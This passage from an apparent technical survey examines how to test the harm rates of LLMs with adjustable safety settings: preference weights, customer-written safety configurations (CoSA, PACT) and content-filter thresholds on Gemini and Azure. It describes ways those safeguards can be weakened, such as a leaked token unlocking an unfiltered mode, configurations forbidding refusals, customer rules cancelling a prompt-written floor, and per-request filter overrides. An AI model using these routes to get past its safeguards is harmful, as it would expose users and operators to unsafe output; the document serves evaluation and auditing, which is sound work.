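If the harm rate is monotone in w, a tester can concentrate on the most permissive setting. None of these papers tests that directly, but Karouzos and Aletras come close. They count "reversals", steps along the grid at which an objective's average score fell even though its weight had gone up. Eleven settings give ten steps. The table shows the reversals in harmlessness for four base models:

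| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights written in the prompt | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Panacea | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Averaging two models | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Hierarchical experts | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

LambdaMix usually moved in the right direction, but Panacea's harmlessness score moved in the wrong direction about half the time. Many of these reversals must have been tiny, because the gap between Panacea's highest and lowest scores was less than 0.2 on every model. This suggests that the weight had little effect, at least in this version, which Karouzos and Aletras adapted to their own training procedure. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) found something similar with a different system. Across seven weightings, the requested weight on safety had almost no correlation with the safety score (−0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement),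 although seven points are too few to prove much. A control with so little effect is less likely to produce a dangerous extreme, but an operator who turns it towards harmlessness may get no protection from doing so.

Averages can hide reversals on individual prompts. LambdaMix had no reversals in average harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B, but when Karouzos and Aletras asked that model about manipulation techniques in marketing, its answers scored 10.6 for harmlessness at w = 0, 5.8 at w = 0.5 and 7.8 at w = 1. By the cost model's scores, the answer at w = 0.5 was more harmful than the one at w = 1, the most permissive setting. Both answers were fairly mild discussions of sales tactics, so the scores may reflect the cost model more than any actual danger.

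*UniARM* (2026) gives a comparable example from PARM, an earlier method. When the weight on helpfulness fell from 1.0 to 0.9, the helpfulness score rose and the harmlessness score dropped. The researchers were promoting a rival method and had reason to pick a striking case. The example still shows that the worst setting for a given prompt can be slightly below w = 1, so a tester who checked only w = 1 would miss it.

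### Harm rates at the extremes, and rare failures

None of these papers reports a harm rate at the extreme weights. Wang and colleagues tested their method on two summarization datasets, where harm was hardly a concern. Zhong and colleagues print one model's answers to a question about ways to steal a car. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refused. With all the weight on helpfulness, it gave instructions along with advice on preventing theft. This example shows that the weight can turn a refusal into a dangerous answer, but not how often it does.

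Li and colleagues measured how often a model resisted attempts to extract harmful answers, but they did this in a test of multitasking, with a router set to an even split between a helpful assistant and a safe one. They also rescaled the results so that the base model scored 0% and a specialist 100%, which hides the underlying rates. Karouzos and Aletras report only average scores, but they recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restricting them where necessary. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) warns that someone can push the preference weight towards helpfulness to get less safe outputs. Researchers recognize this risk, but their evaluations don't measure it because they were designed to compare training methods.

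LambdaMix's average harmlessness score doesn't show how often its outputs are unsafe. At an even split, the average on Qwen3.5-9B was 8.49, which corresponds to an average cost of −8.49, well on the safe side of zero. But the Safe RLHF model that Peng and colleagues examined also had a safe average, and many of its outputs were still unsafe.

Rare severe failures barely affect an average. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 have a cost of −8.5 and one has a cost of 20. The average is then about −8.47, only 0.03 higher than if all 1,000 had a cost of −8.5, whereas the choice of setting moved the score by nearly 2. The failure might also not appear in the sample. If it occurs once in 1,000 responses on average, there is about a 26% chance that 1,354 independent prompts produce none.

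Two common features of these evaluations make rare failures even harder to see. Karouzos and Aletras, like Li and colleagues, used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. In ordinary use, chatbots often choose words with some randomness, so a greedy test might never produce a harmful answer that appears once in 50 ordinary attempts. Li and colleagues also used the same reward models for training and evaluation, so if a reward model mistakenly encouraged dangerous answers, the evaluation would count them as improvements. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* found that longer or more repetitive responses could distort reward-model scores, and recommends human or independent evaluation before deployment.

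### The gap between tested weights

A better evaluation would measure h(w), the harm rate, at every point on the grid. An operator could still choose a weight between two points. If h(w) changes by at most L per unit of w, and the points are s apart, then every untested weight lies within s/2 of a tested one. The harm rate there can exceed the nearest measured rate by at most

L × s/2.

With L = 0.2 and s = 0.1, this is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one percentage point. An L of 0.2 means moving the weight across its entire range could change the harm rate by at most 20 percentage points.

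One percentage point is a large allowance when the aim is a low harm rate. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 clean tests at each of eleven settings, 33,000 in total. Each setting then has an upper bound of about 0.1%, but the bound for the whole range is 1.1%, nearly all of it from the gaps. More tests at the same eleven settings would hardly help. If the tester instead spread the 33,000 tests over 34 evenly spaced settings, the bound at each would rise to about 0.31% and the allowance for gaps would fall to 0.30%, for a total of about 0.61%. (Being confident about all the settings at once takes somewhat more tests in either case.)

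All of this depends on knowing L, and nobody knows it for these systems. The measurements give only a minimum. If the harm rate rises by two percentage points between w = 0.6 and w = 0.7, L must be at least 0.2, but the measurements would miss a sharp peak between those two points. If L were 5, the allowance on the same grid would be 25 percentage points, and we would learn almost nothing from the tests about the weights in between. We can calculate how fast the average cost changes in the idealized theory that links a harm limit to a weight. But average cost never moves the wrong way in that theory, and the reversals in the table suggest that real networks don't follow it closely.

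A model's behavior may change suddenly as w changes. A language model writes one word at a time, and a response that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. With greedy decoding, a tiny change in w that alters the first few words can therefore replace a refusal with a full answer. The harm rate over many prompts may still look smooth if different prompts switch at different weights, but a group of similar dangerous requests might all switch at about the same weight. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that a small change in the strength of an artificial signal inside a model could sharply change which tasks it carried out, and that the same signal could override refusals of harmful requests.

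Equal steps in w also don't produce equal steps in behavior. With three objectives, Zhong and colleagues found that most averaged models bunched in one corner of the score range. *Swiss-Knife* likewise found that averaging adapters produced models that clumped along the front. If most steps on a grid barely change the scores, a few steps must account for most of the change, and a tester should add points there.

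Training may also cover the range unevenly. LambdaMix accepts any weight, but Karouzos and Aletras trained it on only four starting weightings: the two extremes, an even split and one random draw. The schedule begins at an even split and moves outwards, and by about the fortieth of 500 updates the two extreme weightings are within 0.01 of the ends of the range. The random draw stays on one side of the even split throughout. On the other side, the model gets almost no training between the middle and the extreme, so its behavior there depends mostly on interpolation, as it does with averaged models.

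If the harm rate never fell as the weight became more permissive, a tester would not need L, because the rate at any weight would be no higher than the rate measured at the next more permissive grid point.

### Fixing or limiting the weight

A developer who needs only one balance can avoid the problem. Karouzos and Aletras note that, if the weight is fixed, the developer can merge LambdaMix's mixed adapters into the base model before use. This produces a single policy, so a tester can count its harmful responses as with a Safe RLHF model. The developer keeps the more efficient training and loses only the ability to adjust the released model.

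A limited range, such as w between 0.2 and 0.6, is harder to verify. The formulas for mixing adapters accept any numbers, including negative ones and ones that don't sum to one. Karouzos and Aletras varied the strengths of two separately trained adapters independently, from neither adapter to both at full strength. On Qwen3-4B, the range of harmlessness scores was about six times as wide as when the strengths had to sum to one. The software around the model therefore has to enforce the limit on w, and an auditor would have to check that software as well as the model's behavior at the permitted weights. If the developer releases the adapters themselves, anyone can mix them outside the limit.

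## Controllable Safety Alignment: safety rules supplied in the prompt

A preference weight makes a model more or less cautious about everything at once, but customers often need different rules for different subjects. A prosecutor's office has to discuss violent crime in detail but has no use for sexual content. A publisher of children's books in the Arab world wants no mention of alcohol. Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024 and revised in 2025, lets such customers write their own rules. The runtime setting is a text called a safety configuration, which the provider puts in the system prompt.

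### Training a model to follow written rules

Zhang and colleagues first gave existing models the rules and some example answers, without further training. A safety-trained Llama model still refused too much, and a version without safety training often broke the rules. So they developed a training method called CoSAlign.

Zhang and colleagues derived eight risk categories from clusters of their training prompts, such as violence, privacy violations, and financial crime and theft. A configuration can allow or forbid each category, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Ten hand-written templates turn each combination into text, for 2,560 configurations. The experiments probably used far fewer, because the researchers held out three categories (weapons, drugs and sexual misconduct) to test the model on unfamiliar rules. If no training configuration allowed any of those three, the other five would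 give only 32 combinations, or 320 configurations.

Each of about 40,000 prompts appeared with several configurations, including one that allowed every risk in the prompt and one that allowed no risk at all. The model therefore couldn't learn what to refuse from the request alone. GPT-4o and a copy of it with its safety training removed wrote the candidate responses. A GPT-4o judge then listed the risk categories in each response, and the researchers gave it an error score:

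error = 0.1 × (allowed categories present) + 3 × (forbidden categories present) + 1 if it doesn't address the request.

One training example asks how to steal someone's identity, under a configuration that allows financial crime but not privacy violations. Instructions would contain both, giving them an error of 3.1, so training favors a refusal, which has an error of 1. If the configuration also allowed privacy violations, the error for the instructions would drop to 0.2 and training would favor them instead. Even a response containing all eight categories would have an error of 0.8 if the configuration allowed them all. Training therefore always favors a full answer over a refusal when the configuration allows everything in the answer.

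The researchers built 122,000 pairs of a better and a worse response, where the better one never contained forbidden content. They first trained the model to imitate the better responses, then used direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The second stage cut the share of helpful but unsafe responses from 17.2% to 5.2% on configurations of a kind seen in training.

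### What CoSA-Score rewards

Zhang and colleagues summarize a model's performance in one number, CoSA-Score. With N configurations and M prompts for each, it is

CoSA-Score = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ · fᵢⱼ.

Here hᵢⱼ is the helpfulness of the response to prompt j under configuration i, from 0 to 1, and fᵢⱼ is +1 if the response obeys that configuration and −1 if it doesn't. (The formula in the paper omits the division by M, but the reported scores are averages per prompt.)

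A refusal has a helpfulness of 0, so it scores 0 whether or not it was the right response. On a forbidden request, a model can earn points only with a useful answer that stays within the rules. For example, when asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the tuned model followed the children's publisher's rules by writing about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. It makes sense for the score to reward this over a refusal. But some requests have no acceptable answer, and correctly refusing them earns nothing. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that gives fully helpful answers, half of them unsafe. Developers can therefore offset each additional unsafe answer with one more safe, helpful answer elsewhere.

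The average can also hide a bad configuration. In this invented example, each model faces eight configurations with equal numbers of prompts. Every answer is either fully helpful or a refusal.

| Model and configurations | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, seven configurations | 60% | 2% | 0.58 |
| Model A, the eighth | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Model B, all eight | 55% | 2% | 0.53 |

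Model A beats model B with an average score of 0.545, even though it breaks the rules in 30% of its responses at its worst setting.

Another limitation is that a response counts as "unsafe" only if it violates the current configuration. If a configuration allowed all eight categories, no response could count as unsafe in the automatic test. CoSA-Score therefore measures how well a model follows its configuration. To compare harm rates across settings, a tester would have to apply one fixed standard of harm to every configuration, which Zhang and colleagues don't do.

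### Test results

The automatic test has eight configurations with 400 prompts each, 3,200 in total. Five use categories seen in training, and the other three allow a held-out category.

| Model | Score, seen | Helpful but unsafe, seen | Score, unseen | Helpful but unsafe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with rules and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 1.8% | 0.141 | 3.0% |
| Llama after CoSAlign | 0.408 | 5.2% | 0.293 | 8.0% |
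| The same, filtering its own answers | 0.368 | 3.0% | 0.274 | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o with rules in the prompt | 0.264 | 0.8% | 0.212 | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o after the first training stage only | 0.361 | 13.3% | 0.288 | 16.5% |

CoSAlign roughly doubled Llama's CoSA-Score, mostly by increasing the share of helpful and safe answers under seen configurations from 28.6% to 52.0%. It also nearly tripled the share of unsafe answers. When the tuned model checked its own answers and replaced those it classified as unsafe with refusals, unsafe answers fell by almost half, but this filter also removed enough useful answers to lower the score. A developer who chose among these versions by CoSA-Score alone would choose the tuned model without the filter.

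The unsafe shares are averages over configurations, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a share for each one. For the tuned Llama model, 5.2% of 2,000 prompts is 104 unsafe responses. If all of them came from one configuration, its rate would be 26%. Likewise, the 8.0% average on unseen configurations could include one with a rate of 24%. Such concentration is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out.

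Easy prompts also lower the average. Of the 2,000 prompts for seen configurations, 760 asked only for allowed content. If every unsafe response came from the other 1,240, the unsafe rate on those was 8.4%. The same calculation for the unseen configurations gives 12.8%. None of the eight test configurations allowed more than three of the eight categories, so the test didn't cover the most permissive part of the range.

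Zhang and colleagues also built CoSApien, a hand-written test with 40 prompts for each of five realistic configurations, including the prosecutor's office and the children's publisher. One human annotator scored the answers and found 8.0% of the tuned model's responses helpful but unsafe, compared with 23.5% for a Llama model without safety training that was given the rules and five examples in its prompt. Many violations of these rules, such as a glass of wine in a story, would be harmless elsewhere, so 8.0% is not a rate of dangerous answers.

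CoSApien is too small to certify any configuration. The 8.0% amounts to 16 responses, which could all belong to one configuration. Even if all 40 responses for a configuration had been clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate would be about 7%, by the counting rule used for Safe RLHF. It would take about 7.7 million clean tests to support a bound of 0.1% for each of the 2,560 template configurations, and customers can also write rules that no template covers.

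The paper also reports results on four general safety benchmarks, where the tuned model gave safe answers about 98.7% of the time, the same as before training. The system prompt for these tests was "You are a helpful assistant.", with no safety configuration. The result shows that CoSAlign did little damage to the model's default behavior, but the tests didn't measure how the model handles the same dangerous requests under a permissive configuration.

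### Reviewing configurations instead of testing them all

Zhang and colleagues propose that only an authorized person, such as a safety expert at a game company, can submit a configuration to the provider. The provider reviews it, changes it if necessary, and returns an interface with the approved text fixed in the system prompt. The company's staff and customers use that interface and have no direct access to the controllable model.

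Approving configurations replaces an unlimited range of settings with a list, and a tester can treat each configuration on it as a fixed policy. But reading a configuration shows only what the model is supposed to do. The tuned model broke rules that were in its prompt, so reading those rules more carefully would not have revealed the violations. A provider would have to review each configuration and then test the model under it. An auditor would need the results for each configuration, the standards that reviewers applied, and evidence that the software always attaches the approved text.

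Review may also work badly at scale. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested 782 custom GPTs, chatbots that people make by writing instructions for an OpenAI model. OpenAI reviewed such chatbots with automated and manual checks before publishing them in its store, but 58.7% of those tested gave at least one response that broke its usage policies. The figure isn't typical of the whole store, because the researchers chose chatbots for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, where they expected problems. It also isn't a harm rate, because one bad response was enough to fail. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, and a provider with a few dozen vetted customers could review more carefully. The more lasting finding is that most violations came from the underlying models and that customization tended to amplify them. A reviewer who read only the instructions would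 have missed much of the problem.

The safeguard also depends on keeping control of the system prompt. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows the risk with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to behave in three ways, depending on which random string of characters the provider's server adds to the system prompt. Across five English test sets, 0.6% of responses were unsafe in the safe mode and 67.8% in the unfiltered mode, which was intended for internal testing. A wrong string left the model mostly safe, so guessing is not much of a threat, but anyone who obtained the string for the unfiltered mode and could place it in the system prompt could switch that mode on.

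Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users might extract a configuration or try to override it in their own messages. They cite their general safety results as evidence of robustness, but those tests had no configuration for a user to override.

### Better control can make the worst case worse

If a customer's configuration says "Never refuse a request," a model that follows configurations perfectly will answer every dangerous request it can, while a model that ignores them will be exactly as safe as under any other configuration. So if customers may write anything, making a model better at following configurations tends to raise the harm rate at the worst-case setting. The CoSA-Score wouldn't reflect this increase, because the dangerous answers comply with the configuration.

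Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, come close to this case. Their model scores how well a response complies with a given configuration, and a developer can use the scores to train an assistant. In one example, the configuration forbids refusals. Their model adapted to this rule, while two ordinary Llama-based judges did not. Jiang and colleagues didn't train an assistant under that rule, but training on these scores would reward an assistant for not refusing.

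Explicit permission has a large effect on this reward model. Jiang and colleagues gave it harmful responses that each violated a single category. With a strict rule against the category, it flagged 84.3% of them. Deleting the rule lowered this to about 72%, while replacing it with a rule that allowed the content lowered it to about 14%. Reviewers therefore have more reason to look for sentences that grant permission than for missing prohibitions.

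They also used their reward model to train a small Mistral model on the five CoSApien configurations. With one reinforcement learning method, the assistants had the highest CoSA-Scores on all five, but each was less safe than its counterpart trained with an ordinary Llama model as the judge. For the children's publisher, the safety score was 0.766, compared with 0.916 with the Llama judge. Jiang and colleagues consider the Llama-trained assistants too cautious. With a second training method the safety scores were much closer, so some of the lost safety came from the training method.

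The scoring also favored the more permissive assistants. The original formula counts an unsafe answer as −1, but the printed figures are arithmetically impossible under that rule. They fit a version that counts an unsafe answer as 0, the same as a refusal. If that version was used, doubling the printed score and subtracting the average helpfulness gives the original score. On the paper's five-point scale, the children's publisher's assistant then scores 2 × 3.603 − 4.750 = 2.46 and the Llama-trained one scores 2 × 3.475 − 3.800 = 3.15, which reverses their ranking. The ranking also reverses for the prosecutor's office, but not for the other three configurations.

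### Excluding the worst configurations

No sensible provider would approve a rule against refusing, so the worst-case setting is the worst one that review permits. Review works well for blatant cases but less well for ordinary wording, because reviewers can't reliably predict how a change in the text will affect behavior. Jiang and colleagues wrote series of rules for the same category, each meant to be looser than the last, but the share of unsafe responses that a classifier flagged didn't fall steadily. They had to discard pairs of rules that failed a statistical test of which was stricter. When two of the researchers inspected 100 of the remaining pairs, 85% matched the intended order. So even after someone ranks written policies from strict to lax, a tester can't assume that harm rises consistently as the policies get laxer.

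A provider could instead set a floor, a short list of harms that no configuration may allow. Writing the floor into the prompt beside the customer's rules seems unreliable. Jiang and colleagues tested configurations that both forbade and allowed the same content. For violence, their reward model flagged 94.6% of violations when the configuration only forbade them, 0.6% when it only allowed them, and 31.9% when it did both. For privacy violations, adding the permission reduced the flagged share from 95.6% to 8.8%. The share for financial crime stayed higher, at 82.9%. An assistant might resolve such contradictions differently from the reward model, but a customer's rule could plausibly cancel much of a floor that is written only in the prompt.

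In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a minimum level of safety into the model. Their system, PACT, first checks a request against a global policy on critical risks such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. If it finds one, it refuses or redirects the user without checking the customer's policy. Otherwise it follows the customer's policy, which can allow other risky content. The training data included attempts to make the global policy permissive, paired with refusals.

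The PACT researchers describe its global policy as impossible to override, but PACT sometimes responded unsafely when a customer's policy allowed the content and the request triggered the global policy. In these cases, its responses were safe 99.4% of the time on the researchers' own test and 83.3% of the time on CoSApien. The CoSApien figure must come from few prompts, since they used only 179 from CoSApien in total. They also seem to have included only cases where PACT detected a critical risk. If so, both figures leave out any cases it missed.

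A trained floor still narrows the claim a tester has to check. The tester can try to produce the listed harms under the most permissive customer policies available, including ones written to defeat the floor, instead of measuring every kind of harm under every configuration. Si and colleagues didn't run such an attack, and they list manipulation of PACT's risk labels and reasoning as an open problem. For harms the floor doesn't cover, the customer's policy still determines what the model will do, and Si and colleagues advise organizations to audit each custom policy.

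## Content filters with adjustable strictness

PACT trained a minimum level of safety into the model, where a customer's policy could sometimes override it. A content filter's runtime setting is a threshold for how much risk to allow. Because the filter checks requests and responses from outside the model, a customer's written rules don't change that threshold, even if they forbid refusing. For a single request and response, a tester can prove in advance that loosening the threshold never lowers the harm rate, which wasn't possible with preference weights or written policies.

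### The settings that Google and Microsoft offer

Google sells developers access to its Gemini models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model. Google's *Safety settings* guide lists five categories these developers can filter: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the filters. For each category, a classifier rates the probability that the text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium, or high, and the developer picks the rating at which blocking starts. A studio writing video game dialogue might let through more of what the classifier rates as dangerous.

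Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which offers OpenAI's models among others, works similarly, but its classifiers rate severity instead of probability. The table compares Google's settings with those in Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

| | Gemini API | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous, jailbreak | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm |
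| Strictest setting | Block low and above | Block low and above |
| Default | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | Block medium and above |
| Loosest setting without special approval | Off | Block high only |
| Always on | Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children | The four harm filters, except for approved customers |

Azure customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the four harm filters, or to set them to label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft says nobody can currently become one. However, any customer can turn off Azure's separate jailbreak filter.

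Google now leaves its adjustable filters off by default because it considers the models safe enough without them for most uses. In mid-2024, the default in every category was to block content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. A test of Gemini "at default settings" therefore has these filters on for an older model and off for a current one.

### Why loosening a filter can't reduce harm

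Suppose the classifier gives each exchange, a request x and its response y, a risk score s(x, y), and the system blocks the exchange if the score is t or more. Write B(t) for the set of exchanges it blocks. If t′ is higher than t, any score that reaches t′ also reaches t, so

B(t′) ⊆ B(t).

In other words, the stricter filter blocks everything that the looser one blocks. If a blocked exchange counts as harmless, because the user receives nothing, the harm rate is

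h(t) = E[ J(x, y) · 1{ s(x, y) < t } ],

where J is again 1 for a harmful response, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 when it doesn't. Raising t can change the second factor from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so h(t) can't fall. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold. Even a filter that gave each exchange a random score would have a monotone harm rate.

The proof assumes that the model writes the same responses whatever the threshold. Google's guide for cloud customers, *Safety and content filters*, supports this assumption for Gemini. The filters don't directly influence the model's behavior, and the model gets no feedback when they block a response. Google also doesn't update the configurable filter for a model it has already released, so a given threshold should keep its meaning while the model is in use.

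The argument extends to several categories at once, because any one filter can block an exchange. The Gemini API has four levels in each of five categories, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and turning every filter off lets through everything that any other combination would. So 3,000 tests without a failure, run with the filters off, would support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for all 1,024. Ordinary Azure customers choose among three levels in four categories, separately for requests and responses, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. For Azure, the tester should set all eight filters to block only high-severity content and turn the jailbreak filter off.

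The tester must count blocked requests when calculating the rate of harmful responses. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, a strict filter delivers 500 responses, 5 of them harmful, and a looser filter delivers 900, 6 of them harmful. The rate per 1,000 requests rises from 5 to 6, as the proof predicts. But the share of delivered responses that are harmful falls from 1% to 0.67%, so a tester who measured that share would wrongly conclude that the looser filter was safer.

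A tester can also find the harm rate at every stricter setting from one run at the loosest, by recording the classifier's ratings and working out which responses each threshold would have blocked. Microsoft's filter can return a severity rating with each response. On Google Cloud, the Off setting returns no ratings, but BLOCK_NONE returns them without blocking anything. Google restricts who can use BLOCK_NONE, so an outside auditor might need Google's permission to use this method there.

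### Finding the loosest setting

Microsoft's newer documentation describes the Low setting as "least restrictive" and High as "most restrictive", but by its own definitions these labels are backwards, since Low flags content of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content. A tester who relied on the labels to find the least restrictive setting would run Azure at its strictest and mistake the result for an upper bound. Microsoft's how-to guide contains a similar mistake, advising customers to "start restrictive" by choosing higher severity thresholds, which are looser.

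The setting in force may also be looser than the one an operator chose. A single request to Azure can specify a different filter configuration, which overrides the one attached to the model. If the model runs as part of an agent, a configuration assigned to the agent entirely replaces the model's. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose configuration checks user requests and final outputs for violence but has no settings for tools. Azure then doesn't check what the agent sends to its tools or what the tools return.

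According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filtering system is down or takes too long, the request still goes through, with an error message to show that no filtering took place. Customers who aren't allowed to turn the filters off may therefore still receive unfiltered responses. A bound that covers such failures has to come from a test without filters, which an outsider needs approval to run on Azure.

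### Whether the published tests used filters

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes safety tests of Gemma, Google's family of openly released models. All the tests were run without filters, and they found minimal policy violations. Testing without filters was right because anyone who downloads a Gemma model can run it that way.

Google has been less clear about Gemini. *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first models in the family, describes some tests of the model itself and others of a finished product with safety filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists safety filtering among the protections added to products, but doesn't give the filter setting used in the tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) doesn't give one either, and refers readers to the previous model's card for the evaluation approach. The adjustable filters were probably off, since that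 is the default.

Even if the filters were off, these two cards don't give an upper bound on the harm rate, because they report only changes from an earlier model. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.17 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the automated text safety test. Google DeepMind's reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. That is somewhat reassuring about the change, but a reader still can't tell whether the harm rate rose from 1% to about 2% or from 10% to about 11%.

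### Second attempts and second models

The proof covers one exchange, but people blocked by a filter often try again. Suppose 1,000 people ask a risky question directly. With the filter off, the model gives 20 of them (2%) a harmful answer and the other 980 a safe answer that satisfies them. A strict filter blocks all 1,000 requests, but 300 people then disguise the question well enough to pass it. If the disguise also raises the model's rate of harmful answers to 10%, 30 of the original 1,000 people (3%) receive one, even though the filter reduced harm in every individual exchange.

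These figures are invented, and the effect depends on people giving up sooner after a safe answer than after a block. It wouldn't arise with an attacker who works through a fixed list of prompts regardless of the replies, because every prompt that succeeds against the strict filter also succeeds against the loose one. But to find out what happens with people who adapt, a tester would have to run whole conversations, including second attempts, at more than one setting.

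A fallback, which hands a flagged request to a different model, breaks the proof even for a single exchange. The harm rate becomes

h(t) = E[ J_main · 1{ s < t } ] + E[ J_fallback · 1{ s ≥ t } ],

where J_main and J_fallback record whether each model's response is harmful. Raising t moves some requests from the fallback model to the main one. If 100 requests move, and the fallback would have answered 5 of them harmfully but the main model answers only 2 harmfully, loosening the filter prevents 3 harmful responses. A less capable fallback may do less damage with each bad answer, but it may also give more of them. Claude Fable uses a fallback, so its effect there is a matter for measurement. Google's API returns an error when a filter blocks something, which leaves the application's developer to decide whether another model should answer.

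### FlexBench: whether filters adapt to a change in strictness

A filter can have a monotone harm rate and still block the wrong things. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well filters adapt to different standards, using a benchmark called FlexBench with 2,000 user requests and 2,000 request-response pairs. A language model suggested one of five tiers for each item (benign, low, moderate, high or extreme), and human annotators checked and corrected the labels. A filter should allow only benign items under the strict regime, benign and low items under the moderate regime, and benign, low and moderate items under the loose regime.

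Most of the filters had no built-in strictness setting, so the researchers used a separate set of examples to choose the best threshold for each regime. They gave GPT-5 written instructions for each regime instead. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe items the filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. On user requests, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2% lower under the loose regime than under the strict one, where it did best. On responses, the drop was 14.8%. BingoGuard's F1 on requests fell 15.7% between its best and worst regimes, and GPT-5's fell over 8%.

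The reported drops in F1 probably overstate how much worse the filters became, because the share of unsafe items also changes. Half of FlexBench is benign and the other four tiers are equal in size, so 50% of items count as unsafe under the strict regime but only 25% under the loose one. A filter that catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones under both regimes would have an F1 of 0.90 under the strict regime and 0.82 under the loose one. If it caught 80% and wrongly blocked 20%, its F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.67.

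A more serious problem is that a classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe text may score the probability that text is unsafe rather than its severity. Google warns that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. A filter that blocks only high-probability content could then block the first sentence and allow the second. On Google Cloud, the default method blocks text if either its probability or its severity rating is high enough, which should catch more such cases.

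Ding and colleagues trained a filter, FlexGuard, to score severity from 0 to 100, with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three regimes. They report that it is more accurate than existing filters and varies less between regimes. But severity is hard to label consistently, and the language model's labels agreed with the human ones on only 69.9% of requests and 63.2% of responses.

The nested-threshold argument still holds, because it needs only a fixed definition of harm. A tester who cares mainly about severe harm can set J to 1 for severe responses only, and the loosest setting still gives the upper bound on the rate of severe harm. But tightening the filter may do little to reduce that rate.

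### SafePyramid: filters that read a policy

Some filters have no threshold and instead read a written policy each time they run. OpenAI recommends its gpt-oss-safeguard models for this, and Google suggests using a second Gemini model to check content against a developer's own rules. The nested-threshold argument doesn't apply to these filters, because written policies have no natural order from strict to lax. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that the ShieldGemma 2 filter is highly sensitive to how the user describes a safety principle.

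Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, measured how accurately models apply such policies. They wrote 1,000 conversations in ten subject areas and paired each with three policies, making 3,000 policies with 61,699 rules, or about 21 rules each. The filter had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke. They tested ten general-purpose models and five specialized filters, and GPT-5.5 did best:

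| Level | What the policy contains | Exactly right (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Rules that apply independently | 54.0% |
| L1 | Exceptions and conditions that change other rules | 35.3% |
| L2 | The same structure, rewritten with invented concepts | 12.9% |

Naming every broken rule is much harder than deciding whether to block. A filter that finds two of three broken rules fails this test but would still stop the conversation. If errors on different rules were independent, getting all 21 rules right 54% of the time would take about 97% accuracy on each rule, and getting them all right 12.9% of the time would take about 91%. The test is also harder than applying most real policies because L2 uses invented concepts, which the researchers included to stop models from relying on what they already knew.

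The L1 rules matter most for adjustable filters because they show how a longer policy can be more permissive. In one example, a chatbot breaks a rule by giving advice on using a named person's social media posts without explaining that it isn't legal advice. An exception waives that rule when the user is under deadline pressure, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. Adding the exception would therefore unblock a response that met the new requirement and broke only the old rule. A conditional rule can also turn an acceptable response into a violation. With policies like these, a tester can't identify the most permissive policy by counting rules or comparing lengths, and has to test each policy that a customer may use.

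### A fixed floor under an adjustable range

A floor like PACT's is a compromise between a fixed constraint and a deferred trade-off. A developer can build the floor as a filter instead of training it into the model, as Google does with Gemini's always-on protections. Microsoft's programming interface for AI features in Windows has a smaller floor. Developers can choose the low or medium setting but not high, so content with a high risk of harm is always blocked.

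To check a floor of this kind, the tester turns off every adjustable filter and tries to get the model to produce the harms the floor covers. By the nested-threshold argument, the result also covers every stricter setting, so this takes about as many tests as checking the same limit in a model with no settings. The tester can also run the always-on filter by itself on a collection of harmful texts, without first getting the model to write them. A limit that exists only in a model's training can't be tested this way because it has no separate part to run.

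To use these advantages, an auditor needs to know exactly what the floor covers, but Google's guides describe it differently. The API guide mentions core harms such as content that endangers children. The cloud guide lists child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for app developers, gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples. These descriptions may refer to overlapping sets of protections, but an auditor would need a definitive list from Google to write a test for the floor.

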